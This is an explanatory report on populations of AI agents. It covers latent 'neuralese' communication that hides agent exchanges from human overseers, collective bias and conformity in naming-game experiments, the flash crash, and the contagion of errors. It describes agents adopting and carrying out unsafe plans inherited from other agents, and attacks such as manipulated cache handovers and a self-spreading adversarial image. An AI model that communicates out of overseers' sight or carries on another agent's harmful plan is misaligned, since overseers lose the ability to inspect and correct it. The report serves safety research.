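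| Latent Cache Flow | 2 | About 0.5 billion | Different models, though the test with separate information used copies |
| ThoughtComm | 2 or 3 | 0.6 to 8 billion | Copies of one model |

Research has expanded quickly since LatentMAS appeared, but the teams of agents have not grown. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), an October follow-up, still used four copies of one model. Most of these teams also work in a chain, and *Cache Merging as a Convergent Replicated State for Multi-Agent Latent Reasoning* (2026) points out that the result then depends on the order in which the agents pass on their caches. A thousand agents working in parallel would need a way to combine their caches that gives the same result regardless of which agent finishes first.

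Passing internal states is also harder when agents run on different models. If a population uses ten models and each pair needs one translator in each direction, engineers have to train 10 × 9 = 90 translators. A common format could reduce this to 20, with one translator into the format and one out of it for each model. Fu and colleagues say that connecting many models with a reasonable amount of training is still an unsolved problem. Extra copies of a model don't require extra translators, so a population of a million agents running on one model would need none.

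### Where the word "neuralese" comes from

The informal name for such messages, "neuralese", is older than today's language models. In 2017, Jacob Andreas and colleagues published *Translating Neuralese*, about small neural networks that learned to cooperate by passing each other vectors. The researchers translated a vector by looking for a human phrase that would lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. Baronchelli (2026), in *Neuralese in plain English*, notes that the 2017 paper offered the word only tentatively, as something "we might call" these messages.

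The word "neuralese" later came to cover a single model's reasoning as well. In 2024, researchers at Meta introduced Coconut, a method that has a model reason by feeding its last hidden state back in as its next input. LatentMAS applies the same idea to a team of agents. Baronchelli also points to *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, in which neuralese allows longer chains of reasoning that never appear as text. *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands* (Scribner, 2026) describes this as the point in the story when people lose the ability to oversee AI.

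Baronchelli reports that Microsoft now defines neuralese even more broadly, as any AI reasoning or communication that is hidden from humans or unintelligible to them. That would include the message "@D8fB" from the GlossoGen experiment, even though it consists of ordinary characters. A 2025 research agenda on monitoring AI reasoning instead treats neuralese as separate from reasoning encoded in text.

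### Whether deployed agents use it

The broad definition matters because of a claim that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made on 8 December 2026. In *AI safety can't wait*, Smith (2026) warned that technology is moving faster than people's ability to keep the public safe. According to Modern Robotics' *What is 'neuralese'?* (2026), he wrote that agents are beginning to communicate "in language that humans don't understand, called neuralese". Scribner notes that Smith did not say which agents do this or how widespread it is.

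The claim is plausible in Microsoft's broad sense, since agents in several experiments have developed text codes and jargon that people could not follow. The published evidence for the narrower sense, passing vectors or caches in place of text, comes from research systems such as LatentMAS. Reports that some new models reveal less of their reasoning are about processes inside one model, not communication between agents.

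Agents are also much less likely to start communicating this way on their own than to invent a text code. An agent can try out a new abbreviation in any message, because its output is text. But it normally has no access to its own hidden states, and another agent's software could not use them, so someone has to build the connection at both ends. The agents on OpenAI's unsanctioned message board, which had a strong reason to coordinate, used mostly plain English.

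Companies already reuse key-value caches to save computation, for example when many users ask a model about the same document. But the document remains available as text, so this hides nothing from an overseer.

A developer could connect its own agents through their caches without telling anyone, and outsiders would probably see only the final answers. The lack of public examples is therefore fairly good evidence that agents in open populations, whose protocols are published, don't communicate this way, but it is weaker evidence for teams inside AI companies.

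### Whether it would pay

Passing internal states is economically attractive because it is faster. A model has to run once for every token it writes but can read many tokens at once, so a team that writes fewer messages finishes sooner and needs fewer chips. If LatentMAS's fourfold speed-up over teams that communicate in text held for the largest models, a company could run the same team in roughly a quarter of the computing time. A shortage of chips would make that saving more valuable.

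Nobody has published evidence that the benefits of passing internal states carry over to stronger models. The experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters, and several of the gains in accuracy partly reflect extra training. Stronger models may also lose less by using words, because they can explain themselves more precisely.

Caches are also large. Suppose a model has 36 layers and stores 1,024 numbers for each key and each value. Every token then adds 36 × 2 × 1,024 = 73,728 numbers to the cache, or about 147 kilobytes. The cache of a 1,000-token message is about 147 megabytes, whereas the text is about 4 kilobytes. Sending the cache would take more than a second over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, but only about three milliseconds over a 400-gigabit link inside a data centre. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) therefore looks for ways to compress caches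 before agents share them. Interlat's eight hidden states would be far smaller, though they did not work well on unseen tasks.

Passing hidden states also makes debugging harder. When agents communicate in text, an engineer can read the messages to find which agent introduced a mistake. Zou and colleagues gave LatentMAS a "debug mode" that converts an agent's hidden states into readable text. This helps to locate errors, but the conversion discards some of the information that made the hidden states useful.

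Security is a greater concern between strangers. A company can scan incoming text for suspicious instructions, but it has no equally simple way to inspect a cache. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind* (2026) studies attacks on LatentMAS that exploit these handovers. The sender takes a risk too, because a cache holds a record of everything the agent has read. If the shop's agent sent its cache to the courier's agent, it might reveal that the shop, which meant to offer only 9 euros, would pay up to 12. The agent can leave that out of a text message. The providers of closed models, whose internal workings are not public, would also have to give outsiders access to hidden states they now keep private.

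Many principals will want readable records in any case. If a parcel goes missing, the shop and the courier need to establish what each agreed to, and neither could prove it to a court with a list of numbers. Some developers may also accept a loss of performance to keep their systems readable. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models prohibits neuralese, and Semafor's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* reports that the team's leader, Mustafa Suleyman, thinks keeping people in control will require giving up some capability.

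Nearly all these obstacles are smallest for a developer that runs thousands of copies of its own model in its own data centre. The copies need no translators, the links between them are fast, no outsider sends or receives a cache, and the developer can have the last agent write a report in English. If latent communication spreads, it will probably start among such copies, while agents with different principals continue to exchange text.

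## Why a population can behave differently from its members

A group of agents can settle on something its members would not choose alone, even if every message is a single readable word. Each agent reacts to what the others have done, and its reaction changes what the others see next. Researchers have traced this process most completely in the naming game, which is simple enough to describe with equations.

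### The naming game

In the naming game, agents meet in random pairs and each chooses a word. Both gain if the words match. An agent remembers its own recent rounds but has no information about the rest of the population. The agents only have to agree on a word, which does not have to stand for anything, unlike the cards in the signalling game.

Mathematicians study a version in which agents follow a fixed rule instead of pursuing a reward. *Consensus and ordering in language dynamics* (Castelló, Baronchelli and Loreto, 2009) describes it for two words, A and B. Each agent has a list that contains A, B or both. Agents interact in pairs. The speaker says a word from its list, picking at random if it has two. If the listener also has that word, both agents keep only that word. If not, the listener adds it to its list.

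Let *a* be the share of agents that have only A, *b* the share that have only B, and *c* the share that have both. In a large population, the first two shares change at these rates:

d*a*/d*t* = −*ab* + *c*² + *ac*

d*b*/d*t* = −*ab* + *c*² + *bc*

One unit of time is a round, in which there are as many meetings as there are agents. The three terms of the first equation come from different kinds of meeting:

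- −*ab*: An agent with only A hears B and adds it to its list, so it no longer counts towards *a*.
- *c*²: Two agents that have both words always match. Half the time they match on A, which adds two agents to *a*.
- *ac*: An agent with only A meets one that has both. If the first speaks, the second drops B. If the second speaks, it is as likely to drop B itself as to make the first agent add B, so on average nothing changes.

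Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the rate at which A's lead changes:

d(*a* − *b*)/d*t* = *c*(*a* − *b*)

As long as some agents have both words, *c* is positive and any lead grows. With an exactly equal split, the population could stay at about 38% with each word alone and 24% with both. But a few chance meetings are enough to put one word ahead, and near that balance a lead doubles about every three rounds. Among 1,000 agents, a lead of 10 would become about 20 after three rounds and 40 after six. The time to reach consensus grows only with the logarithm of the population, so each tenfold increase in size adds about the same number of rounds.

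Consensus also requires agents to give up the losing word often enough. In *Non-equilibrium phase transition in negotiation dynamics*, Baronchelli, Dall'Asta and colleagues considered agents that delete the other word after only some of their matches. If agents delete it less than a third of the time, any lead one word gains over the other shrinks, and both words survive.

These equations stay the same if A and B are swapped, so when both words start out equally common, each should win half the time. If one wins much more often, the agents must be treating the words differently.

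### Biases that appear only in company

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play the game. In most of the experiments, 24 agents chose from ten letters and could see their last five rounds. Each agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The prompt did not mention a population, so the agents had no instruction to seek wider agreement.

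Populations of agents running on each of four models settled on a single letter as a convention, without central direction. For three of the models, this took no more than 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents also reached consensus.

Populations settled on some letters much more often than others. Sometimes individual preferences explained this. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, most picked "A" on their first move, and their populations always settled on it. But in the main experiment, populations of agents running on Llama 2 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured some of the ten available letters even though the agents showed no significant preference when tested alone. This is called a collective bias, a tendency in the group's outcomes that differs from its members' individual tendencies.

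Ashery and colleagues looked for the cause in a game with only two letters, Q and M. On their first move, agents running on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from half. By the third move, the average over the eight likeliest histories had risen to 56.3%. Two of those histories are mirror images of each other:

| First round | Second round | Chance of going back to the first letter |
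|---|---|---|
| Agent played M, partner played Q | Agent played Q, partner played M | 84.8% |
| Agent played Q, partner played M | Agent played M, partner played Q | 45.1% |

An agent that treated the letters alike would have the same chance in both rows. Llama 3.1 usually returned to M after two failures but returned to Q less than half the time. This gives M a small lead, which grows as agents copy what has worked. Every agent has this bias, but a tester would find it only by giving an agent a history of failed rounds.

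### When a few members refuse to change

An agent that abandons an established convention on its own no longer matches its partners, so conventions tend to last. A committed minority, whose members never change their word, can still overturn a convention. *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) adds such a minority to the two-word game. The minority always says A, and everyone else starts with B.

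The result changed abruptly when the minority made up about 10% of the population. Just below that threshold, about 65% of agents still had only B, and the time before they all switched grew exponentially with population size. Just above it, the whole population switched, and the time this took grew only logarithmically. In laboratory experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%.

Among the language models that Ashery and colleagues tested, the threshold ranged from 2% for Llama 3 to 67% for Llama 2. One committed agent was enough in a population of 48 Llama 3 agents, while committed Llama 2 agents had to outnumber the rest two to one.

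The threshold also depended on which word the population had already adopted. It took more committed agents to displace the word that a population tended to favour, and Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the word they favoured less without any committed agents. The 2% result therefore applies to a convention that was already fragile. An attacker with access to the same model could still find such conventions by running a private population.

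### How the number of agents changes the outcome

Most experiments compare one agent with a group of a fixed size. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) varied the group size in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They tested four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which they call Qwen) on eleven pairs of words, many of them socially charged, such as "man" and "woman". The words were only labels in the game, so choosing one was not a judgement about any person or group.

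Running a language model for every move would have made large populations too expensive to simulate, but an agent in this game has few possible memories. It remembers at most five rounds, and each round has four possible combinations of its own word and its partner's. That makes 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible memories. For each one, Flint and colleagues extracted the model's probability of choosing either word. A simulated agent then only had to look up its current memory in a table of these probabilities and draw a word at random according to them. The simulations closely matched direct runs of the models. Quadir, writing for City St George's, University of London, reports that the simulations covered populations from two agents to a million.

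Interaction could change a bias in three ways:

- In amplification, a population settled on the word its members already leaned towards, and did so more reliably than their individual leaning would suggest. With "American" and "Mexican", the favoured word was "Mexican".
- In induction, members with no initial preference formed a population that had one. With "White" and "African", it usually settled on "African".
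- In reversal, the population settled on the word its members initially disfavoured. With "straight" and "gay", members leaned towards "straight" but the population favoured "gay".

The standard naming game can produce only amplification, because its agents' preferences never change. But a language model's preference depends on its memory, and different models respond differently to the same memory. Agents were almost equally likely to begin with "her" or "his", whichever of the four models they ran on. Populations running on Qwen and Phi then converged on "her", while those running on GPT and Llama converged on "his".

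The reversal on "straight" and "gay" appeared in Llama populations only when they had six or more agents. In a small group, the first few choices quickly fill every agent's memory, so the outcome tends to follow the agents' initial preference. In a larger group, the first few choices are less likely to decide the outcome, and the agents' responses to mixed histories have time to shift the group toward the other word. Someone who tested only groups of two to five would have concluded that the population had the same preference as its members.

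Larger populations were also more predictable. This is how often GPT populations settled on "African" and not "White":

| Number of agents | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

The pattern resembles coin tosses, where the share of heads varies widely in ten tosses but hardly at all in 10,000. As chance averages out, what remains is the direction in which the agents' responses push. Flint and colleagues describe this with an equation for an unlimited population:

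d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ*P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

Here *x*ₖ is the share of agents with memory *k*, and *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent with memory *i* will have memory *k* after meeting an agent with memory *j*. The sum counts the agents that acquire memory *k*, and the first term counts those that lose it. For most pairs of words, the equation gives one of two results. Either only consensus on the favoured word is stable, or consensus on either word is stable but a population of newcomers starts from a point that leads to the favoured one.

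The population size at which the outcome became certain varied widely. Two agents were enough for Llama with "short" and "tall", whereas Qwen needed about 10,000 with "Black" and "White". Large Llama populations could also remain mixed, without reaching consensus, when the words were "old" and "young" or "less" and "more". No single group size would therefore have been adequate for testing all four models.

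The experiment was limited in that all the agents in a population ran on the same model, any agent could meet any other, and they had only two words to choose from. Flint and colleagues call their results "collective misalignment", but they define this as a gap between what members prefer and what the group chooses, without comparing either with human values. Under this definition, a population that reversed its members' harmful preference would count as misaligned.

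A population that mixes agents running on different models may behave differently from one whose agents all run on the same model. Emergence World is the series of simulated worlds whose second run produced the agents' dialects. In its first run, agents that had behaved well among others running on the same model reportedly changed their behaviour in a mixed population. Testing a population of only one model would miss such an effect. As with the dialects, though, only repeated runs could rule out chance.

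### Following the majority

In the naming game, agents gain by matching. Language models also tend to follow a majority when nobody rewards them for it. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, told one agent at a time what all the others thought about a question with two possible answers, then asked for its own opinion. The agents kept no memory of earlier turns. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, nearly all the responses fitted one formula:

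*P* = ½[tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*)) + 1]

*P* is the probability that an agent chooses the first opinion. The current majority, *m*, runs from −1, when all the other agents hold the second opinion, to +1, when they all hold the first. *β* is the strength of conformity, and *h* is the agent's own leaning. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1.

Suppose that *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.1. An agent in an evenly divided group chooses the first opinion about 60% of the time. If 90% of the group holds the second opinion, the agent chooses the first only about 6% of the time. A large population in which more than 95% hold the second opinion would therefore stay that way, even though each member would lean slightly towards the first in an evenly divided group.

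Physicists use the same formula for magnets, which can stay magnetised against a weak outside field. The formula gives two stable states only if conformity is strong enough compared with the leaning. This condition held for more than 60% of opinion pairs with Google's Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini and 30% with ChatGPT. On "renewable energy" versus "fossil fuels", Gemma's leaning was so strong that the population returned to renewable energy whatever its starting point.

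De Marzo and colleagues also added agents that never changed their opinion and later removed them. In one case, 35 of these agents permanently shifted the opinion of a population of 50 ordinary agents on how to classify gender. In another, 225 failed to produce a lasting shift on energy. The paper warns about small numbers of adversarial agents, but 35 added to 50 is a large faction. It is more worrying that the population's opinion stayed shifted after they were removed, even though no individual agent remembered them.

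Conformity does more harm when the minority is better informed. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents a false news story. Seven searched popular coverage, which repeated the story, and three checked specialist sources, which corrected it. After five rounds of discussion, a separate agent summarised the evidence and gave a verdict, wrongly calling the story true in six of ten runs.

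In a second experiment, a moderator had to choose a remedy for a faulty smartphone. Analysts who had read customers' complaints wanted to slow the processor, while engineers who had found a software bug wanted to fix it. The engineers were right. With seven analysts and three engineers, a moderator that initially favoured the engineers' plan abandoned it by the final round in every run. With seven engineers and three analysts, following the majority helped, as a moderator that initially favoured the analysts' plan switched to the engineers' plan in three-quarters of runs.

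These experiments do not fully separate the effect of the group from the effect of the evidence it was given. The popular sources in the news experiment had well-known names and high engagement, which might have misled a single agent too. Comparing the group with one agent that read all the same material would show how much harm the discussion did. The Anthropic experiment on divided information made that comparison, and its results suggest that the group itself can cause harm.

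### Hundreds of agents sharing a resource

The agents in those groups had no reason to want different outcomes. A larger group can also do worse when its members' interests conflict. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied such conflicts in three games in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*.

Models wrote each strategy in ordinary language and then turned it into a program. The programs played the games, so the models did not have to make every move and people could inspect the strategies beforehand. For each game, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 programs when told to favour the group and 512 when told to favour themselves.

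In the public goods game, each player either keeps one unit or contributes it. The contributions are doubled and shared equally among all *n* players. Everyone ends up with two units if all contribute and one if nobody does. But each player gets back only 2/*n* units from their own contribution, so a player who contributes loses half a unit in a group of four and about 0.97 units in a group of 64.

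In the collective risk game, the group avoids a disaster if at least half its members contribute. In the common resource game, players harvest something that regrows, such as a forest, and can exhaust it.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could see how well others were doing. Users tended to copy the model and the attitude, group-minded or selfish, of those who had earned more. After 2,000 generations, welfare was much lower in large groups. In this table, 0% is the worst total the players could get and 100% the best:

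| Game | Welfare in groups of 4 | Welfare in groups of 64 | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Part of this decline comes from the rules of the games. A player loses more by contributing to a public good when the group is larger, so selfish people would also be tempted not to contribute. When groups are small, some also happen to consist entirely of group-minded players, and their success encourages others to copy them.

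But a group can do badly even without selfish members. Gemini's programs managed the common resource well in groups of four. In groups of 64, they reached only about half the best possible welfare, even when every program had instructions to favour the group. A strategy restrained enough for four players may not be for 64.

Willis and colleagues also reported, in the abstract of their first version, that newer models tended to produce worse outcomes than older ones when agents put individual gain first. The revised version compares three recent models and does not repeat this finding, so the original result is weak evidence of a trend.

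The programs could not talk to one another, recognise individual players or rewrite their strategies during a game. Real agents may be able to do all three. These abilities could help them build reputations and punish those who take too much, but could also help them cooperate against outsiders, for example by keeping prices high. Willis and colleagues present their results as signs of risk, not as forecasts.

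### Whether safety carries over from members to the population

All these experiments bear on the claim that safe members do not guarantee a safe population. One sound counterexample is enough to establish this claim, and the two driving models that blocked an emergency vehicle provide one. The claim does not imply that populations are usually worse than their members. In the smartphone experiment, for example, a majority of engineers usually corrected a mistaken moderator.

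The limits of individual testing depend on what "safe" means. It is not enough for a model to behave well when it has no history. In the naming game, Llama 3.1 looked neutral on its first move but became biased by its third.

A stricter standard would require an agent to behave well after every possible history. Flint and colleagues predicted the behaviour of huge populations from a table of one model's responses, so Quadir's article goes too far in saying that "no amount of single-agent evaluation" would reveal the outcomes they found. But such a table would be hard to complete for agents that do real work. If an agent in the two-word game remembered 100 rounds instead of five, it could have about 2 × 10⁶⁰ possible memories. Agents that read documents and write free text have far more. In practice, testers have to run populations, and the reversal at six agents is a reason to run them at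 several sizes.

Even the stricter standard might not be enough, because harm can depend on the total of many actions. Each of Gemini's group-minded programs might pass a test for taking a modest share of the forest, but whether that share is modest enough depends on how many others are harvesting and how much they take.

### Are the settings too artificial?

Real agents have instructions, tools and reasons to prefer one option, and they seldom choose between two letters for points, as models do in the naming game. The game's prompts are also unusual because the model has to say which word "Player 1" should pick, as if it were an observer rather than a player. Flint and colleagues chose this wording partly to avoid triggering the models' safety training.

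In a richer version of the experiment, agents gave short reasons for their choices. Neutral members still produced biased populations, and the bias still grew with population size, but whether the reversal still occurs needs further testing. Baronchelli and colleagues' study of new names provides some support from less restricted settings, since shared vocabularies also formed in simulated towns and on a public social network. It did not test whether those populations acquired harmful preferences.

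Another version of the objection is that artificial agents are poor substitutes for people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that a population of agents reproduced a human pattern in which cooperation declined and then stabilised, although the individual agents did not behave like individual people. Realistic group behaviour therefore does not show that the individual agents are realistic. This is a serious problem for researchers who use agents to simulate human societies, but it matters much less to Ashery and colleagues, who wanted to know how AI agents themselves behave.

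Simple games give good evidence that a mechanism exists but little evidence of how often it causes harm. For example, no one is harmed when a population settles on M instead of Q. To estimate the danger in settings such as hospitals or marketplaces, researchers would need to study agents working there and measure harm independently of the agents' own preferences.

### Do the prompts produce the results?

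The group's behaviour would not be surprising if the prompts had told the agents what to do, so Ashery and colleagues took several precautions against this. They shuffled the order of the letters for every agent in every round, tried two other wordings of the prompt, and replaced the letters with random strings. They also tested a version of Llama 3.1 without the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Bias appeared each time. Flint and colleagues changed the payoffs, the length of the agents' memory and the amount of randomness in their choices, and their results also held.

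Other results depend heavily on wording. Huang and colleagues built a chain of five agents to choose a medical treatment. The second agent recommended the correct plan from clinical guidelines, and the third, playing a senior doctor with poor judgement, recommended the wrong one. With neutral prompts, the final decision was correct in all ten runs. When the prompts for the last two agents described the doctor as highly experienced, the decision was wrong in all ten, even though those prompts also warned that authorities can make mistakes.

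*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) examines whether agents adjust their contributions to the size of a shared risk and the behaviour of others, or contribute about the same amount regardless. It calls a nearly constant level of contribution under a fixed prompt a "default". If a population cooperates because of such a default, its success in one game is weak evidence that it would succeed in another with a different prompt or a higher risk.

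Sensitivity to prompts is a good reason to distrust exact figures, such as a 60% error rate from ten runs, but it does not mean that safe members guarantee a safe population. A message from another agent enters a model's input just as a designer's instructions do, although models may give it less weight. The praise for the senior doctor that the designers supplied in the medical experiment could come from the doctor's own agent in an open population.

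## Speed, contagion and correlated failure

How much harm a misleading message does depends partly on how far it spreads before a person can respond. Agents interact at machine speed if many rounds of interaction pass before a human supervisor can notice a problem and act on it. A round is the time an agent needs to react to what others have done, so what matters is a ratio:

rounds before a response = supervisor's response time ÷ length of a round

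A trading program that reacts in a millisecond completes 1,000 rounds in the second or so that an attentive person needs to react. A language-model agent that takes ten seconds to read and answer a message is 10,000 times slower than the program. But if its supervisor checks the logs once an hour, it completes 360 rounds between checks. At ten seconds a round, the naming-game populations that agreed within 15 rounds would have taken at most two and a half minutes to do so.

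### The crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented failure at machine speed is the US stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Staff at two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published their findings that September. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists the findings, and a blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reproduces most of the staff's summary.

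Prices were already falling that day because of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and it finished in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had used manual trading and programs that took account of price, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

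Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much for long. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts and then began to sell as well. Their trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived. If traders double the volume by passing contracts back and forth, a program that targets 9% of volume will sell twice as much.

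The futures price fell about 3% in four minutes. In the next 15 seconds or so, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's total, but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The price dropped another 1.7%. Meanwhile, other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

At 2:45:28, the futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased somewhat, more buyers appeared, and the price began to recover. The exchange's owner, CME Group, reported that the index future rose from about 1,056 points to 1,097 in the next three minutes. Five seconds is too short for people to work out what went wrong, so the pause probably helped mainly by interrupting the programs' reactions to one another. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were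 rising, so its sales alone were not enough to keep the market falling.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined records of individual transactions and found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. Their programs did not malfunction, and a tester checking whether each one was behaving as usual would have found nothing wrong. An earlier version of the study concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made prices more volatile.

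Individual shares suffered a second crisis after the futures market had begun to recover. Many firms' trading systems had paused automatically so that staff could check for bad data and excessive losses, and a significant number of firms then withdrew from the market. Each firm acted prudently, but together they left some shares with almost no buyers. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from the shares' values shortly before, some at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. A pause across the whole futures market had helped, but the firms' separate pauses worsened the shortage of buyers. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes a new rule that stopped trading in a share on all US exchanges for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes.

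### Crashes too brief for people to react to

Much shorter crashes were already common. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues searched share prices for cases in which a price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 such crashes and spikes between 2006 and 2011, more than ten per trading day. The study appeared in a journal in 2013 as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*.

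These events followed a different statistical pattern when they lasted less than about a second. For comparison, a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate. Johnson and colleagues infer that programs alone determine prices over these shorter periods, while people influence them over longer ones.

They attribute the frequent crashes to crowding. In their model, each program uses the last *m* price movements, and there are 2^(*m*+1) possible strategies. Very fast programs have to be simple, so *m* is small. With *m* = 3, there are only 16 strategies, so 1,000 programs would average more than 60 per strategy. Programs that share a strategy buy and sell together without having agreed to. The size of price swings then grows in proportion to the number of programs, *N*, rather than to √*N*. A hundredfold increase in programs would make the swings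 100 times as large instead of ten times.

Johnson and colleagues had no data on who made each trade, so they inferred the crowding from prices. A single very large order could also push a price down many times in a row. The study is strong evidence that prices often moved too fast for people to intervene, but weaker evidence that crowding was the cause.

### How far the comparison with trading programs goes

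Like trading programs, language-model agents can act without approval, work for different principals and react to one another's actions. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes how a similar feedback loop could arise among agents that trade electricity. In this hypothetical scenario, a favourable forecast leads a few agents to buy, which raises the price. Others buy because the price is rising, and news reports about the rise attract still more buyers. Trading software already has the abilities that these steps rely on.

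Language-model agents are much slower than trading programs and can use a far wider range of strategies, so the crowding that Johnson and colleagues describe need not occur for the same reason. An agent that reads "sell everything" can also question the instruction, whereas the fund's program could not check whether its sale made sense.

Trading programs affect one another mainly through prices and orders, while language-model agents exchange text, which can contain a false claim or an instruction about almost anything. Exchanges can also halt trading and cancel trades afterwards. An open population of agents may have no one with similar powers, and no one can undo a blackout or the publication of private data.

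### How an error spreads

Contagion is the spread of an error, an instruction or a way of behaving from one agent to another through contact. Suppose an agent passes a false claim to ten others, and each has a 15% chance of adopting it and passing it to ten more. On average, each case leads to 10 × 0.15 = 1.5 new ones. The average number of new cases at step *k* is therefore 1.5^*k*, which reaches nearly 1,000 at the 17th step. If each step takes ten seconds, 17 steps take under three minutes.

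| Chance of adoption | New cases per case | New cases at step 5 | At step 10 | At step 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 11% | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 15% | 1.5 | 7.6 | 58 | 985 |

At 9%, the spread dies out after about ten cases in total, including the first, while at 15% the total reaches nearly 3,000 by the 17th step. A small difference in how readily agents believe one another can therefore greatly change how far something spreads if it crosses the threshold, which here is 10%.

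These figures are averages. Even with a 15% chance of adoption, there is about a 20% chance that all ten of the first agent's contacts reject the claim, and about a 37% chance that the spread eventually dies out. But a large population produces many errors. If ten start independently, the chance that they all die out is about one in 20,000.

### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that each agent passes the claim on only once. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, use a model in which agents can repeat an error in every round and can also drop it. If every agent hears from *c* others, the number of cases at first changes in each round by a factor of

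1 − *δ* + *βc*

where *β* is the chance that one contact leads to adoption and *δ* is the chance that an agent drops the error. The error spreads if *βc* is greater than *δ*. With ten contacts and a 9% chance of adoption, *βc* is 0.9. If agents never drop the error, the number of cases nearly doubles every round, and the spread dies out only if they drop it more than 90% of the time. The reassuring result at 9% therefore depends on agents that do not repeat themselves.

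The error also spreads more slowly as fewer agents are left to adopt it. The nearly 3,000 cases in the example could not occur in a population of 1,000.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues planted false claims in small teams of agents and fitted their model to the results. The estimated chance of adopting a claim ranged from 37% to 92% per contact, while the chance of dropping it was never above 2.5% per round. A decentralised team had the lowest chance per contact, but its members heard the claim from many teammates, and 98% of them ended up adopting it. In a layered team, where messages passed from stage to stage, the chance per contact and the final share were both 92%. These agents were supposed to build on one another's work, so the adoption figures are probably too high for agents that are strangers to one another.

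Another simplification is that each contact has the same effect. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that repetition provides social reinforcement, so a claim may become more convincing as more agents repeat it, much as a committed minority can lead a population to adopt its word. Agents may also store unverified claims in a shared memory, where others can find them long after the original conversation.

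Unsafe plans can spread between agents, as false claims can. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) separate the chance that an agent originates an unsafe plan from the chance that it adopts one. They tested four model set-ups in 20 scenarios. Agents took a harmful action in 0% to 5% of cases on normal tasks, but in 40% to 95% of cases when they had to continue another agent's unfinished work that already contained an unsafe plan. The latter rate was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when someone asked them directly to take the same harmful action.

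A population of agents that almost never start trouble could therefore still spread it. GlossoGen similarly found that weaker models could learn a language but not invent one. However, Wu and colleagues supplied the unsafe plans themselves and measured only one handover, so they did not show that agents would pass a plan on repeatedly. Ordinary messages also probably influence an agent less than unfinished work does.

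There is some evidence that an attack can spread repeatedly from one agent to another. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) cites the Agent Smith experiment as a demonstration of infectious behaviour. In the experiment, agents that could process images met in random pairs. Wu and colleagues explain that a manipulated image placed in one agent's memory spread through the simulated population in these meetings. An attacker had designed the image to spread, so the experiment provides little evidence about how far an accidental error would travel.

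### Agents that make the same mistakes

Agents can also make the same mistake without any contact, because they run on the same or similar models. These correlated failures matter most when designers rely on agents to check one another.

Suppose each agent answers a yes-or-no question wrongly 10% of the time, and a group decides by majority vote. If the agents' mistakes are independent, a few extra agents make the group very reliable. But if half of each agent's mistakes come from a blind spot that all the agents share, every agent is wrong on the same 5% of questions.

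| Number of agents | Group's error rate if mistakes are independent | Group's error rate with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 5.0% |

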